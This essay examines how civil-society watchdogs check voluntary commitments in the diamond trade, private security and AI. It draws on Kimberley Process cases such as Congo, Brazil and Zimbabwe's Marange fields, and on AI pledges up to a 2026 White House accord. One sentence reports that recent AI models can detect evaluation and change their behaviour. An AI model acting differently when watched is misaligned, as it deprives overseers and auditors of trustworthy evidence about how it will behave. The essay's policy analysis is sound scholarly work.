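# Civil-society watchdogs as enforcers of company commitments in diamonds, private security and AI

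## Voluntary commitments and the groups that check them

Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies make about their own conduct and that no law requires them to keep. They are common in industries where governments have found it hard to agree on binding rules or have not wanted any. Non-governmental groups, known as watchdogs, often check these commitments by comparing what a company does with what it promised and publishing the result. A watchdog cannot fine, ban or prosecute anyone, so it can change a company's conduct only through others who are able to penalize the company.

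Governments and NGOs have argued over the diamond trade's certificates for more than twenty years, and over the code for private security companies for more than fifteen. AI developers made their first promises only in 2023, and their latest in September 2026.

### Three sets of promises

The Kimberley Process, in force since 2003, is an agreement that governments made with one another after a campaign by NGOs. Member governments certify each export of rough diamonds as free of "conflict diamonds", meaning stones that rebel movements sell to pay for wars against legitimate governments. Each member writes the rules into its own law and trades rough diamonds only with other members. The industry added its own pledge, a system of warranties in which sellers vouch for the origin of their stones. If a member breaks the rules, the other governments can agree to remove it, which cuts off its legal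 access to most of the world market. A company that ships stones without a certificate is subject to the customs law of the country it ships from or to. NGOs attend as non-voting observers, in a group named the Civil Society Coalition.

Private security companies guard embassies, convoys and mines, often in places where the courts barely function. The question of who is accountable for their guards became urgent in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. A year later, seventeen states brought together by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross endorsed the Montreux Document, which restates states' existing duties under international law when they hire or host these companies, without adding new ones. In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private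 Security Service Providers, which has rules on the use of force, detention and the vetting of staff. They made this commitment to their clients and to the governments that had pressed for it. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which governments, companies and civil society run jointly, has overseen the code since 2013. It can suspend or expel members but cannot fine them, and an expelled company can still work for clients that do not require membership.

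Companies made the first AI pledges to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The eight commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same matters came into force, but there was no penalty for breaking them. There was also no mechanism to monitor what the companies did afterwards, which Wang and colleagues regard as the central design flaw.

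In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and what the company will do as a model approaches that point. "In the extreme", the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. The text contains no penalty, but the signatories also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society take part in assessing whether a company follows its framework.

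The frameworks are promises that each company writes for itself, makes to the public, and can rewrite. For most of their short history, breaking one had no formal consequences, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it.

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.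 An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, and ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". There is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so the companies seem largely free to choose who examines them and how.

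### Monitoring, certification, auditing and enforcement

People often use "monitor", "certify" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter. To monitor is to gather information about someone's conduct over time and compare it with a standard. Anyone may do this without permission, but a monitor sees only what is public, what leaks and what witnesses are willing to tell. To certify is to declare that a product or company meets the standard, where that declaration allows something otherwise forbidden. A parcel of rough diamonds, for example, needs a Kimberley certificate to cross a border. An auditor examines records, sites or systems against set criteria, with access that the audited company grants and usually pays for. Auditors therefore see far more than monitors do, but are often much less free to discuss what they find.

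Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman (2019), in *Enforcers Beyond Borders*, define enforcement as action aimed at compelling compliance with the law, as opposed to encouraging or facilitating it. They argue that scholars have classified too much NGO work as advocacy when it is enforcement. NGOs gather evidence against particular lawbreakers, sue them, prosecute them and occasionally seize their equipment. In 1991 Greenpeace brought a successful private prosecution against the chemical company Albright & Wilson for discharging heavy metals into the Irish Sea. The ships of Sea Shepherd, an anti-whaling group, have confiscated illegal drift nets. Their later book, *Vigilantes beyond Borders* (2022), extends the argument across human rights, the environment and corruption.

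They arrange these activities on a spectrum from indirect to direct enforcement. Direct enforcement has some effect even if no government reacts, for example because a net has been removed or a judge has to hear a case. Indirect enforcement, which means surveillance and investigation, has no effect unless a government then acts.

One of their cases illustrates that dependence. The Wildlife Justice Commission, an NGO that investigates trafficking networks, gave the Vietnamese authorities a case file of some 5,500 pages on traffickers operating there. The authorities did not act on it. The group then presented its evidence to a panel of international lawyers at a two-day public hearing in The Hague, and a string of arrests and prosecutions followed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman conclude that the hearing compelled Vietnam to act. That may be right, but they rely on the group's own website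 and a magazine report, and nobody knows what the police would have done without the hearing. It is clear enough that the hearing presented the same evidence to a different audience.

The Commission also had the advantage that trafficking in ivory and tigers was already a crime in Vietnam, and police could make arrests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman deliberately study only the enforcement of such "hard" law, and say that enforcement of soft law tends to rest on persuasion and shaming. Most of the promises described above are soft law or even less binding. A group that catches an AI developer breaking a voluntary pledge usually has no prosecutor to send its evidence to, so it isn't really an enforcer, at least until a legislature, a regulator or a customer makes the pledge binding.

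According to a review by Schmitz (2023), the book argues that NGO enforcement is essential where governments are unable, rather than unwilling, to enforce the law effectively. But commitments are often voluntary only because governments are unwilling to require them. Schmitz also criticizes the book for taking the good intentions of mostly Western NGOs for granted, and cites a 2016 complaint that the World Wide Fund for Nature had abused indigenous people in Cameroon during its anti-poaching work. Few watchdogs that publish reports could do that kind of harm, but they are unelected, and they choose whom to investigate and which failures to call serious.

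### Who acts on a finding

Watchdogs over voluntary promises would have poor prospects if governments were their only audience. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2010) examines regulation in which the state plays a smaller role. It places several dozen regulatory schemes on a "governance triangle" whose corners are states, firms and NGOs, with each scheme closer to the actors that have a larger share in running it. Firms alone control many of the schemes. Very few are in the middle zone, where all three share control, because bargaining is difficult among three parties that distrust each other. The Kimberley Process is one of those few.

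The map is useful because the actors at each corner have different abilities. Firms know the business and can carry out a standard, but they are not independent of the people they regulate. NGOs are independent and can mobilise public opinion, but they lack money, managerial capacity and knowledge of the business. ICoCA, which came later, would belong in the middle with Kimberley. On the same criteria, the White House and Seoul AI commitments fall along the edge between states and firms, and an AI company's safety framework falls in the firms' corner. NGOs have almost no role in running any of these AI commitments, so an AI watchdog works from outside the scheme it checks.

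Abbott and Snidal argue that in schemes without state backing, the pressure has to come from buyers, investors, employees and the wider public. A finding can also have consequences for a company through the state or through the positions that NGOs sometimes hold inside a scheme, which makes six routes in total.

A watchdog can inform a regulator or a court. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a British NGO, alerts governments to suspected illegal fishing off West Africa, and by its own account the evidence has led to arrests and millions of dollars in fines. A watchdog can also influence buyers, especially large, well-known firms. A retailer such as Home Depot, once under pressure, can demand certified timber from suppliers that shoppers have never heard of. It can influence investors, including those without ethical aims, because disasters like the one at the Bhopal chemical plant give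 them a financial reason to read safety reports. It can also appeal to employees. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its staff protested. No watchdog started that protest, but one could start a similar protest in future. Where a scheme gives NGOs seats, they can vote inside it, as civil society members of ICoCA's board do. A group whose presence lends a scheme credibility can also withdraw its endorsement, as Global Witness did in 2011 when it left the Kimberley Process, which it had campaigned for.

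Leverage doesn't have to be used every time to be effective. A company that expects its largest customer to read a watchdog's report may fix the problem before the report is published. This makes leverage hard to measure, because there is no scandal to record where it works best.

Abbott and Snidal are not optimistic about these substitutes for the state. Consumers know little about what happens far away, cannot tell a strict scheme from a lax one, and soon move on to other issues. A boycott needs many scattered people to keep it up, and may hurt the workers it was meant to help. Pressure can also push a company toward a weaker scheme. When NGOs pressed American forestry firms to join the strict Forest Stewardship Council, the industry created its own certificate, which some scholars blame on the campaign's aggressiveness. Abbott and Snidal reckon that, for most firms, the costs of joining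 a demanding scheme exceed the benefits they can see.

### Four questions for every case

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a standard test of accountability from political theory, drawn from the work of Mark Bovens, to AI governance. Outsiders must be able to observe an agent's conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. The test suits a regulator that already has rules and penalties. A watchdog has neither, so the questions for each case are slightly different: what the watchdog could see, who could act on it, what the company stood to lose, and whether the promise was precise enough for a breach to be identified.

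Watchdogs first need to see what companies are doing, because the rest of their work depends on it. When Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments, eleven got zero for the security of their model weights, meaning that the researchers found no public document sufficient to show that the company had kept this part of its promise. Some of the eleven may protect their weights very well but disclose nothing for legitimate security reasons, and a watchdog cannot distinguish them from negligent companies. Unlike diamonds, recent AI models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a system may therefore not establish how it will behave.

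An answer to the question of who could act should name a person or office with a power, and "the public" is rarely specific enough. Under the 2026 accord, the external auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, which can act on them. A watchdog would have to learn of the findings before it could show them to anyone else, and none of the clauses reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires their publication.

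How much a bad reputation hurts a company varies widely with what it sells and to whom. Abbott and Snidal observe that makers of designer clothing see dangers in a bad reputation that makers of undifferentiated hardware do not, and that activists overlook whole sectors of small firms. A company also weighs the harm to its reputation against what it would give up by keeping its promise. A week of bad press may get it to publish a missing document, but is unlikely to make it hold back a product on which it has spent heavily while its rivals release theirs.

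Precision is the easiest of the four to overlook. Wang and colleagues complain that the White House commitments give no criteria that would settle whether a company has fulfilled them. One passage commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. To score companies, the researchers had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and develop their own criteria for what counted as a yes. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a given summit is far more precise, since it is easy to check after the summit whether a company has published one. But the promises that are easiest to check tend to be about paperwork, and a company can keep one of those by publishing a thin document on time. The 2026 accord commits its signatories to "robust internal controls", but the clauses as published set no deadline for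 having them.

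## How campaigners won a place in the Kimberley Process

On 1 July 1998 a United Nations embargo took effect on all Angolan diamonds that the country's government had not certified. The Security Council wanted to cut off the income of UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola's long civil war, but UNITA kept finding buyers. That December Global Witness, a British NGO known for investigating how illegal timber paid for war in Cambodia, published *A Rough Trade* (1998). The report called the role of diamonds in the war "well known and much reported" and accused governments of flouting the embargo. It devoted sections to Belgium, Zambia and De Beers, the conglomerate that dominated the trade. The press release for the launch, *Is the price of diamonds too high?* (1998), estimated that UNITA had earned $3.7 billion from diamonds since 1992. De Beers responded the next day, and Global Witness answered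 with *Why De Beers could and should be doing better* (1998) the day after that.

Partnership Africa Canada (PAC), a coalition of Canadian and African NGOs, did the same for Sierra Leone, where Revolutionary United Front rebels were smuggling diamonds into Liberia in exchange for arms. In *The Heart of The Matter*, Smillie, Gberie and Hazleton (2000) argued that no peace would last until someone dealt with how the country mined and sold its diamonds. After interviewing illicit miners and smugglers on three continents, they blamed the war largely on greed and corruption in the international diamond industry.

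UN investigators soon backed both groups. In 2000 a Security Council report on Angola confirmed what the NGOs had written about the industry's complicity. At the end of that year, a second panel of experts confirmed the diamond connection in Sierra Leone. In October 2001, according to Global Witness' *Diamond industry still funding Angolan civil war* (2001), UN monitors reported that sixteen companies in Belgium, Israel and South Africa were still dealing in conflict and illicit diamonds. Experts appointed by the Security Council were harder for governments to dismiss than NGOs, which could be accused of having an agenda.

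### What the industry feared

Ian Smillie, who co-wrote the Sierra Leone report and then argued PAC's case for years, has written the fullest insider's account of what followed. In *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, Smillie (2005) attributes the industry's change of position to how concentrated the market was. De Beers had until recently controlled more than 80 percent of rough diamond production, and as much as 90 percent of the world's rough stones passed through Antwerp. Campaigners therefore had two large, visible targets instead of thousands of family firms.

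De Beers was also selling a product whose value was almost entirely sentimental. It had kept prices high for decades by holding back supply and spending hundreds of millions of dollars on advertising, and a sustained campaign linking diamonds with mutilated children could have undone that work. Supporting controls would probably cost it little, because by 2000 it had sold all its alluvial sources, the shallow river deposits that rebels could work with shovels.

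The NGOs never called for a boycott. They knew that one would hurt hundreds of thousands of miners and polishers in poor countries, and Botswana and Namibia had built much of their growth on diamonds. Rapaport's *Global Witness Is Watching* (1999) describes Global Witness urging shoppers to ask the trade, and De Beers by name, what controls it would introduce. Smillie's claim that there was never an explicit campaign aimed at consumers therefore isn't quite right, although Global Witness wasn't asking them to stop buying diamonds. By 2001 more than 200 organisations, including Oxfam and Amnesty International, had joined the coalition, and the press was running stories about "blood diamonds" worldwide, so the industry could see that consumers might stop buying even though no one had threatened it.

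The industry's account of its motives is fairly close to the campaigners'. Eli Izhakoff chaired the World Diamond Council, which mining, trading and jewellery companies created in 2000 to deal with conflict diamonds. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up*, he said it was important to assure the consumer that their "symbol of love" was not tainted. The two sides differ more over who deserves the credit, though their accounts may both be true. The World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process* (2019) traces the certification system to a working paper by the council's own experts, while Global Witness (2006) recalls that NGOs helped write the technical document.

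The fear lasted well after the scheme began. In September 2006, three months before the release of the Hollywood film *Blood Diamond*, the council launched a website about the good that diamonds do and bought full-page advertisements in ten large newspapers.

### How much the campaigners caused

Some of this would have happened without the campaigners. The Security Council had introduced certificates for Angolan diamonds in mid-1998, months before *A Rough Trade* appeared. In February 1999, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British government would take up the report's recommendations. The minister replied that officials had met Global Witness and that Britain was already working in the UN sanctions committee to tighten the measures against UNITA (Hansard 1999). Governments wanted to cut off money to particular rebel armies, and they would presumably have kept trying.

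The Angolan certificates did not work, though, because smugglers took the stones to other countries and exported them from there. Belgian customs recorded diamonds from Gambia, which has none. Stopping this required a system that covered every country, which governments alone were much less likely to create. The United States, Russia and China were at first hostile, chiefly because of the work, cost and trade regulation involved. South Africa, which had a large diamond industry to protect, called the first meeting in Kimberley in May 2000 and led the talks. Smillie himself doubts that NGOs or companies could have played that role. It seems fair to credit the campaigners with putting a worldwide scheme on the agenda and frightening the industry into supporting it, and South Africa with getting it negotiated.

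The campaigners deserve less credit for ending the wars. *Killing Kimberley?* (2006), by Partnership Africa Canada (PAC), acknowledges that the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone were over before the scheme started. But PAC thinks the publicity and negotiations had already made it harder for warlords to sell their diamonds.

### A seat without a vote

The NGOs had negotiated as equals, but the agreement that governments reached at Interlaken in November 2002 reduced both them and the industry to observers. It also lacked the independent monitoring the NGOs had wanted. A country could be reviewed only if there were "significant indications of non-compliance" and the country consented. Smillie writes that the NGOs considered leaving for good, which would probably have wrecked the scheme and brought on the consumer war that the industry feared. They stayed on the private condition that monitoring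 and statistics improved.

In return, campaigners gained seats as observers on the working groups, the small committees that do most of the scheme's business by conference call. These include the groups that monitor members and compare their trade figures. Observers may also raise a complaint about any country's compliance. Only governments make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so an observer cannot block a decision. Even so, Smillie thought in 2005 that governments gave serious objections from NGOs as much weight as anyone else's.

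Winning places on review visits took the NGOs another year of bargaining. They were asking for a review of every member every three years (Amnesty International's *Conflict diamonds*). Israel and Australia opposed regular monitoring, and Israel imagined many activists going through its dealers' accounts. The NGOs explained that they wanted to check each government's system of controls and would leave company accounts to the government. Shortly before a meeting at Sun City in October 2003, the NGOs, the World Diamond Council and the Israeli government agreed on voluntary reviews by teams that would include one person from the NGOs and one from industry. Few governments could refuse a review without appearing to have something to hide, and take-up was high. The Kimberley Process (2006) reported to the UN General Assembly that 34 of its 47 members had received a visit by November 2006.

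### How a review visit works

A visit requires the consent of the country being visited. Governments, industry and NGOs nominate experts, and an expert who has been on earlier visits leads the team. Teams normally have five members, with no more than two from any one government or observer group, according to Benson's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, a World Diamond Council guide to the rules in force since 2019. In the early years all members paid their own way, so some governments sent nobody.

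The team spends up to a working week in the country, where a local Kimberley official coordinates the visit. Its members look for evidence that the country meets each of the scheme's requirements. They check, for example, whether records show a certificate for every shipment and whether the certificates would be hard to forge. According to the 2005 checklist that Smillie reproduces, they should typically go to the office that issues certificates, the mines department, customs and the police. They may also meet companies and visit mines.

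The leader then coordinates a draft report and sends it to the chair of the Kimberley Process and to the government under review. The final version goes to the chair of the monitoring group. All members of the scheme can read it, but it almost never becomes public. The government is expected to report any changes in its next annual report. Anything stronger needs a decision by the other governments, which a single veto can block. For that reason, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition was very pessimistic in its *Closing remarks KP Plenary* (2025) about the chance of governments ever declaring more stones to be conflict diamonds.

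An NGO expert on such a team is closer to an auditor than to an ordinary watchdog. The expert sees customs files that outsiders could not get and helps write a report that few of them will read. Benson defends the secrecy by arguing that people speak frankly behind closed doors, and that the aim is to get results and "not simply to name and shame". Results would justify the secrecy, but they have not come.

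The American review of June 2005 suggests that they often didn't. Six people spent three days in New York and Washington, led by a vice president of Alrosa, the Russian diamond company, who represented Russia (JCK's *Kimberley Process delegation reviews U.S. operations*). According to Partnership Africa Canada, the team recommended random customs checks and audits of traders, which the two NGOs had recommended a year earlier without effect. In September 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending periodic inspections of shipments.

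### The Republic of Congo

If there are credible signs that a country is breaking the rules, the chair can send a review mission, which is more of an investigation. The first mission that led to a member's removal went to the Republic of Congo, the smaller of the two Congos.

PAC had published a warning about Congo-Brazzaville in June 2002. *Hard Currency* (Dietrich, 2002) described how the country had exported hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of diamonds over two decades. The Kimberley Process still admitted Congo-Brazzaville in 2003, because its regulations looked adequate on paper. The country then had to submit trade and production figures like every other participant, and the figures made no sense. Canada, which chaired the Process in 2004, pressed the Congolese government to accept a mission.

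The team visited Congo from 31 May to 4 June 2004. A South African official led it, and it included experts from PAC and the World Diamond Council. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reports the team's confidential findings. Congo was exporting about 5.2 million carats a year, roughly a hundred times its estimated production, and had recorded no imports that could explain the difference. Its officials were declaring the stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, while the average market price was $75.90. On 9 July, the Canadian chair removed Congo from the scheme. Congo denied everything and called the decision arbitrary.

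Once the scheme had a chair willing to act, the case took a few months. By then, two years had passed since PAC's report and eighteen months since the scheme began. The NGOs probably contributed most during the negotiations, when they insisted that members share comparable statistics with one another. After that, the gap was hard to overlook even without an activist to point it out, and Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) remarks that the mission "could hardly fail to notice" it. But Canada, as chair, still had to decide to send the mission, and NGOs worried at the time that later chairs would be less aggressive.

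Congo also had few defenders. The neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo, which was losing diamonds across the river, welcomed the exclusion, as did the diamond industry, which again cited consumer confidence. Congo could still trade legally with other countries outside the scheme, such as Lebanon. Global Witness (2005) found in Lebanese customs data that Lebanon had imported $156 million of rough diamonds from Congo. The Kimberley Process later readmitted Congo, after the country convinced experts that it had tightened its controls.

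### Brazil

In Brazil the NGOs did the investigating themselves. On 19 August 2004 the national mining department issued Kimberley Certificate 64 for 6,877 carats bound for Dubai. Exporters needed receipts tracing their diamonds to a registered mining claim, and this parcel's receipts led to two. PAC's researchers visited both claims and found that nobody had ever mined them. The parcel's price was also inconsistent, at $2.97 million on the sales receipt and $983,000 on the certificate.

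Partnership Africa Canada (PAC) took this to the department before publishing it. An official replied that the diamonds had left the country and little could be done. PAC published the report in May 2005, and the department rejected it. In November the Brazilian delegation brought a rebuttal, with photographs of busy diggings, to the Kimberley Process's annual meeting. PAC's *Fugitives and Phantoms* (2006) points out that the pits in the photographs were on a neighbouring claim, and that the department's own map showed the two claims as untouched.

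On 10 February 2006 about 260 federal police and 50 tax agents raided 34 addresses and arrested the official who had written the rebuttal. Two dealers whom PAC had named went into hiding and gave themselves up a week later. Brazil suspended all diamond exports that month. PAC had discovered that the registered owner of the two claims, officially the country's sixth-largest diamond producer in 2004, had died in 2001. The fourth-largest turned out to be an occasional waiter whose tax address was a homeless shelter.

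The government's internal review concluded that 49 of the 147 certificates it had ever issued were fraudulent, and that they had covered an estimated $46 million of stones (Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2006)). Brazil apologised to PAC in June and resumed exports in September under new rules. The raids came eighteen months after the false certificate and nine months after PAC published its evidence.

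PAC's second report mentions that exports had already stopped, so it can't have caused the suspension, although *Killing Kimberley?* places the suspension after it. The police raids are the likelier cause, and PAC's first report probably helped to bring them about. PAC, which has an interest in taking the credit, says that prosecutors had read the first report and taken it seriously, that the raids were aimed mainly at the two dealers it had named, and that the police were particularly interested in Certificate 64. The tax service might have caught the same men anyway, since the suspected crimes included tax evasion and money laundering. It is less likely that the mining department would have rechecked its own certificates if PAC had not shown one of them to be false.

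The Kimberley Process itself did very little. Its review team arrived in June 2006, thirteen months after PAC's first report, and had not finished its own report when the new rules took effect. In its 2006 submission to the UN, the Kimberley Process conceded that its reviews would have missed some cases of weak or total non-compliance for lack of time to do "penetrating research". PAC could spend months on one certificate.

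The scheme did help indirectly. Its rules were part of Brazilian law, so the police could investigate faked certificates and act on evidence from Partnership Africa Canada (PAC) that the mining department had rejected. Any effect on the wars in Africa is doubtful. The police alleged that some of the stones came from African conflict zones, but PAC later acknowledged that the false certificates may have covered only diamonds mined illegally in Brazil.

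### Guyana and Ghana

PAC published a similar investigation of neighbouring Guyana in April 2006. It found that a significant share of the country's diamonds had illegally crossed at least one border before being presented for export. Six months later, neither the government nor the Kimberley Process had reacted.

The case of Ghana shows how a UN report could add to the pressure from campaigners. In November 2005 Global Witness described how diamonds from rebel-held parts of Côte d'Ivoire were leaving through neighbouring countries. The Kimberley Process passed resolutions and sent a review team to Ghana and Togo, but the team's report was still a draft ten months later. In October 2006 UN experts told the Security Council that up to $23 million worth of these diamonds was entering the legitimate trade each year, much of it through Ghana. The Kimberley Process had an envoy in Ghana before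 the end of the month. At a meeting in November, its members gave Ghana three months to repair its controls or risk losing its place, and required outside experts to oversee its exports in the meantime. PAC had gone into the meeting fearing that the Kimberley Process might collapse. Afterwards it revised the overview of its report *Killing Kimberley?* to say that much of its pessimism had been misplaced, and that the report "may have been instrumental in shaping events".

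## Zimbabwe's Marange diamonds and the decision to leave

Villagers in Marange, a dry, remote district of eastern Zimbabwe, found diamonds in June 2006. President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, started a rush by declaring the fields open to anyone, and five months later the police moved in. Human Rights Watch's June 2009 report *Diamonds in the Rough* describes officers killing and beating miners and exploiting the lawlessness they were there to stop. By October 2008, more than 35,000 people were mining or buying diamonds there.

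On 27 October the army took over. Helicopters with mounted automatic rifles flew over the fields, and soldiers fired live ammunition indiscriminately, according to Human Rights Watch (2009). The operation lasted three weeks and killed more than 200 people. In the first twelve days of November, the hospital morgue in Mutare, the nearest city, received 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds. The hospital ran out of room and turned trucks away.

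Zimbabwe was nearly bankrupt at the time and struggling to pay its soldiers. Human Rights Watch concluded that the operation was partly a way to let key units enrich themselves. Brigades took turns in Marange, where soldiers formed mining syndicates and forced villagers, including children, to dig.

Human Rights Watch had good evidence for a place under military control. It had sent researchers twice in February 2009, and they interviewed more than 100 people, including soldiers, police officers and medical staff. That June, Zimbabwe's deputy mining minister told a Kimberley Process meeting in Namibia that the security forces had killed nobody, the Mail & Guardian reported. The Kimberley Process sent a review mission, as it had to Congo-Brazzaville five years earlier. The mission largely agreed with the NGOs. It found that the armed forces had committed abuses, that smuggling was pervasive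 and that Zimbabwe had failed to meet the minimum requirements of membership, and it recommended suspending the country.

### A halt to exports

The members met in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009 and did not suspend Zimbabwe. They agreed instead on a "joint work plan", which Human Rights Watch describes in *Deliberate Chaos*, its follow-up report from June 2010. Under the plan, Zimbabwe would withdraw the army from the fields in phases, with no deadline, and the police would take over security. Nobody could legally export a shipment of diamonds from Marange until a monitor acceptable to both sides had examined and certified it.

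The halt was a real penalty, though a weaker one than suspension, which would also have covered Zimbabwe's two other diamond mines. But many of the stones never went through legal channels. One senior official at the mines ministry believed that smugglers were taking as much as 60 percent of them, and an illegal market was thriving in a small town across the border in Mozambique. Government controls were lax even for the licensed companies. Staff at one of them, Mbada Diamonds, moved about 300,000 carats to Harare airport for export without the responsible agencies knowing. The ministry stopped the sale only after the company's chairman had advertised it in national newspapers and announced it on television.

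By 2010 the watchdogs had less access to Marange than before. Human Rights Watch could not get in and did its interviews in Harare and Mutare. The army and police also turned away a parliamentary committee that wanted to know how the companies had obtained their mining rights. Outsiders depended on a few local groups, such as the Centre for Research and Development in Mutare, which Farai Maguwu directed.

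### The arrest of Farai Maguwu

The Kimberley Process had appointed a South African, Abbey Chikane, as its monitor. On 25 May 2010 Maguwu met him at the Holiday Inn in Mutare and briefed him on the abuses, the smuggling and the army's continued presence. Two days later, four intelligence agents and a dozen police officers came to Maguwu's office. They arrested one employee, held him for nine hours and made clear they were looking for Maguwu. Police then beat and detained Maguwu's relatives. He had gone into hiding, but gave himself up on 3 June to protect his family. His lawyers said the police intended to charge him with publishing falsehoods to Chikane.

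When journalists asked Chikane about the raid, he said that "some naughty intelligence person" had opened his bag, copied private emails from member governments and sent them to the state media. Maguwu belonged to the Civil Society Coalition and had been giving information to the scheme's monitor, but by 11 June neither Chikane nor the European Union official who led the scheme's monitoring group had spoken publicly on his behalf. Chikane's reports focused on technical matters such as security around the mining sites, and in early June he recommended certifying Marange's diamonds as conflict-free. Human Rights Watch called for an independent investigation into Chikane's role.

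Maguwu's place in the coalition gave him access to the monitor but did not protect him from the government he was reporting on. The pressure he faced was far harsher than the subpoenas that AI watchdogs have received. A later agreement between Zimbabwe and the Kimberley Process was meant to improve matters by making local NGOs an official "Local Focal Point", with the right to enter Marange and report formally to the scheme.

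### Why Marange's stones were not conflict diamonds

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as stones that fund rebellions, so the definition didn't cover diamonds from a field that the Zimbabwean army killed 200 people to take over. Human Rights Watch argued that concern for human rights was implicit in the scheme's mandate, and that members should classify the stones as conflict diamonds because the abuses were as serious as those of rebel armies. Members didn't do so, and the case against Zimbabwe had to rest mainly on smuggling and poor controls, which a government can fix, or appear to fix, without withdrawing its soldiers.

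The other obstacle was the consensus rule. In a December 2011 essay, Smillie complained that vetoes had blocked almost every reform proposal for seven years. Suspending Zimbabwe would have required the agreement of Zimbabwe itself and every government friendly to it.

Consensus could also have worked against Zimbabwe. Once the members had agreed to halt exports, any one government could in principle have kept the halt in place by refusing to lift it. The United States seemed the most likely to do this, since it had its own sanctions against Zimbabwe, but it abstained when the question came up in November 2011, as Campbell noted in *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process*. The NGOs would surely have blocked the exports, but they had no vote.

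Global Witness had two other complaints, about Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire. By 2006 it was clear that smugglers were taking all of Venezuela's diamonds out of the country. Smillie writes that the Kimberley Process "argued and dithered" and then accepted a false assurance that mining would stop. The scheme's definition did cover Côte d'Ivoire's diamonds, which came from rebel-held territory, but Global Witness judged that the scheme had failed to deal with that trade too. The World Diamond Council answered that the scheme had suspended both countries while it tried to improve their controls. Suspension stops legal exports, but Venezuela's diamonds were being smuggled out, and Ivorian diamonds could get certificates in neighbouring countries such as Ghana.

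### The walk-out and the boycott

The Democratic Republic of Congo chaired the scheme in 2011 and hosted both of that year's meetings in Kinshasa. At the first, in June, the chairman gave two companies permission to sell Marange diamonds, and the coalition walked out, according to AFP's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). A note to a later coalition statement dates the walk-out to June 2010, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because Charmian Gooch, a founder of Global Witness, wrote in *Global Witness Founding Director's statement on NGO Coalition walk-out* (2011), dated 27 June 2011, that it happened "last week" in Kinshasa. Gooch warned governments that they had a very narrow window to turn the situation around.

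The coalition boycotted the annual meeting that autumn. In its absence, the members agreed to let exports resume from the Marange operations they judged compliant. In a statement that Global Witness published the next day, the coalition complained that the deal removed any meaningful link between exports and the work plan. Smuggling was still widespread, the army was still deeply involved in mining, and small-scale miners still had no legal way to work. The scheme had given up what the coalition called its "main point of leverage" over Zimbabwe.

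The deal also took away the Local Focal Point's official status, although local groups kept their access to the fields. Maguwu, by then free, was in New York to receive an award from Human Rights Watch for his work in Marange. He called the agreement "a pure business deal".

It is hard to say whether the coalition would have done better by attending. The NGOs might have argued for keeping the Local Focal Point's status, which governments may have found easier to remove with nobody there to object. But the NGOs had already made their case on the exports in person in June, and the chairman had overridden them.

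On 5 December 2011 Global Witness wrote to the chair to give up its place as an observer.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). An organisation takes complaints more seriously if it thinks the person complaining might leave, but those who leave first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, since a boycotter leaves for a time and offers to come back if things improve. The coalition had used voice for years and boycotted one meeting before its best-known member left.

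Smillie had already resigned in 2009, but as an individual. Partnership Africa Canada (PAC), the NGO he had represented, stayed in the scheme until 2017, when it left under its new name, IMPACT. The two departures are easily confused, and the Enough Project, an American NGO that worked with Global Witness, did so in its own account.

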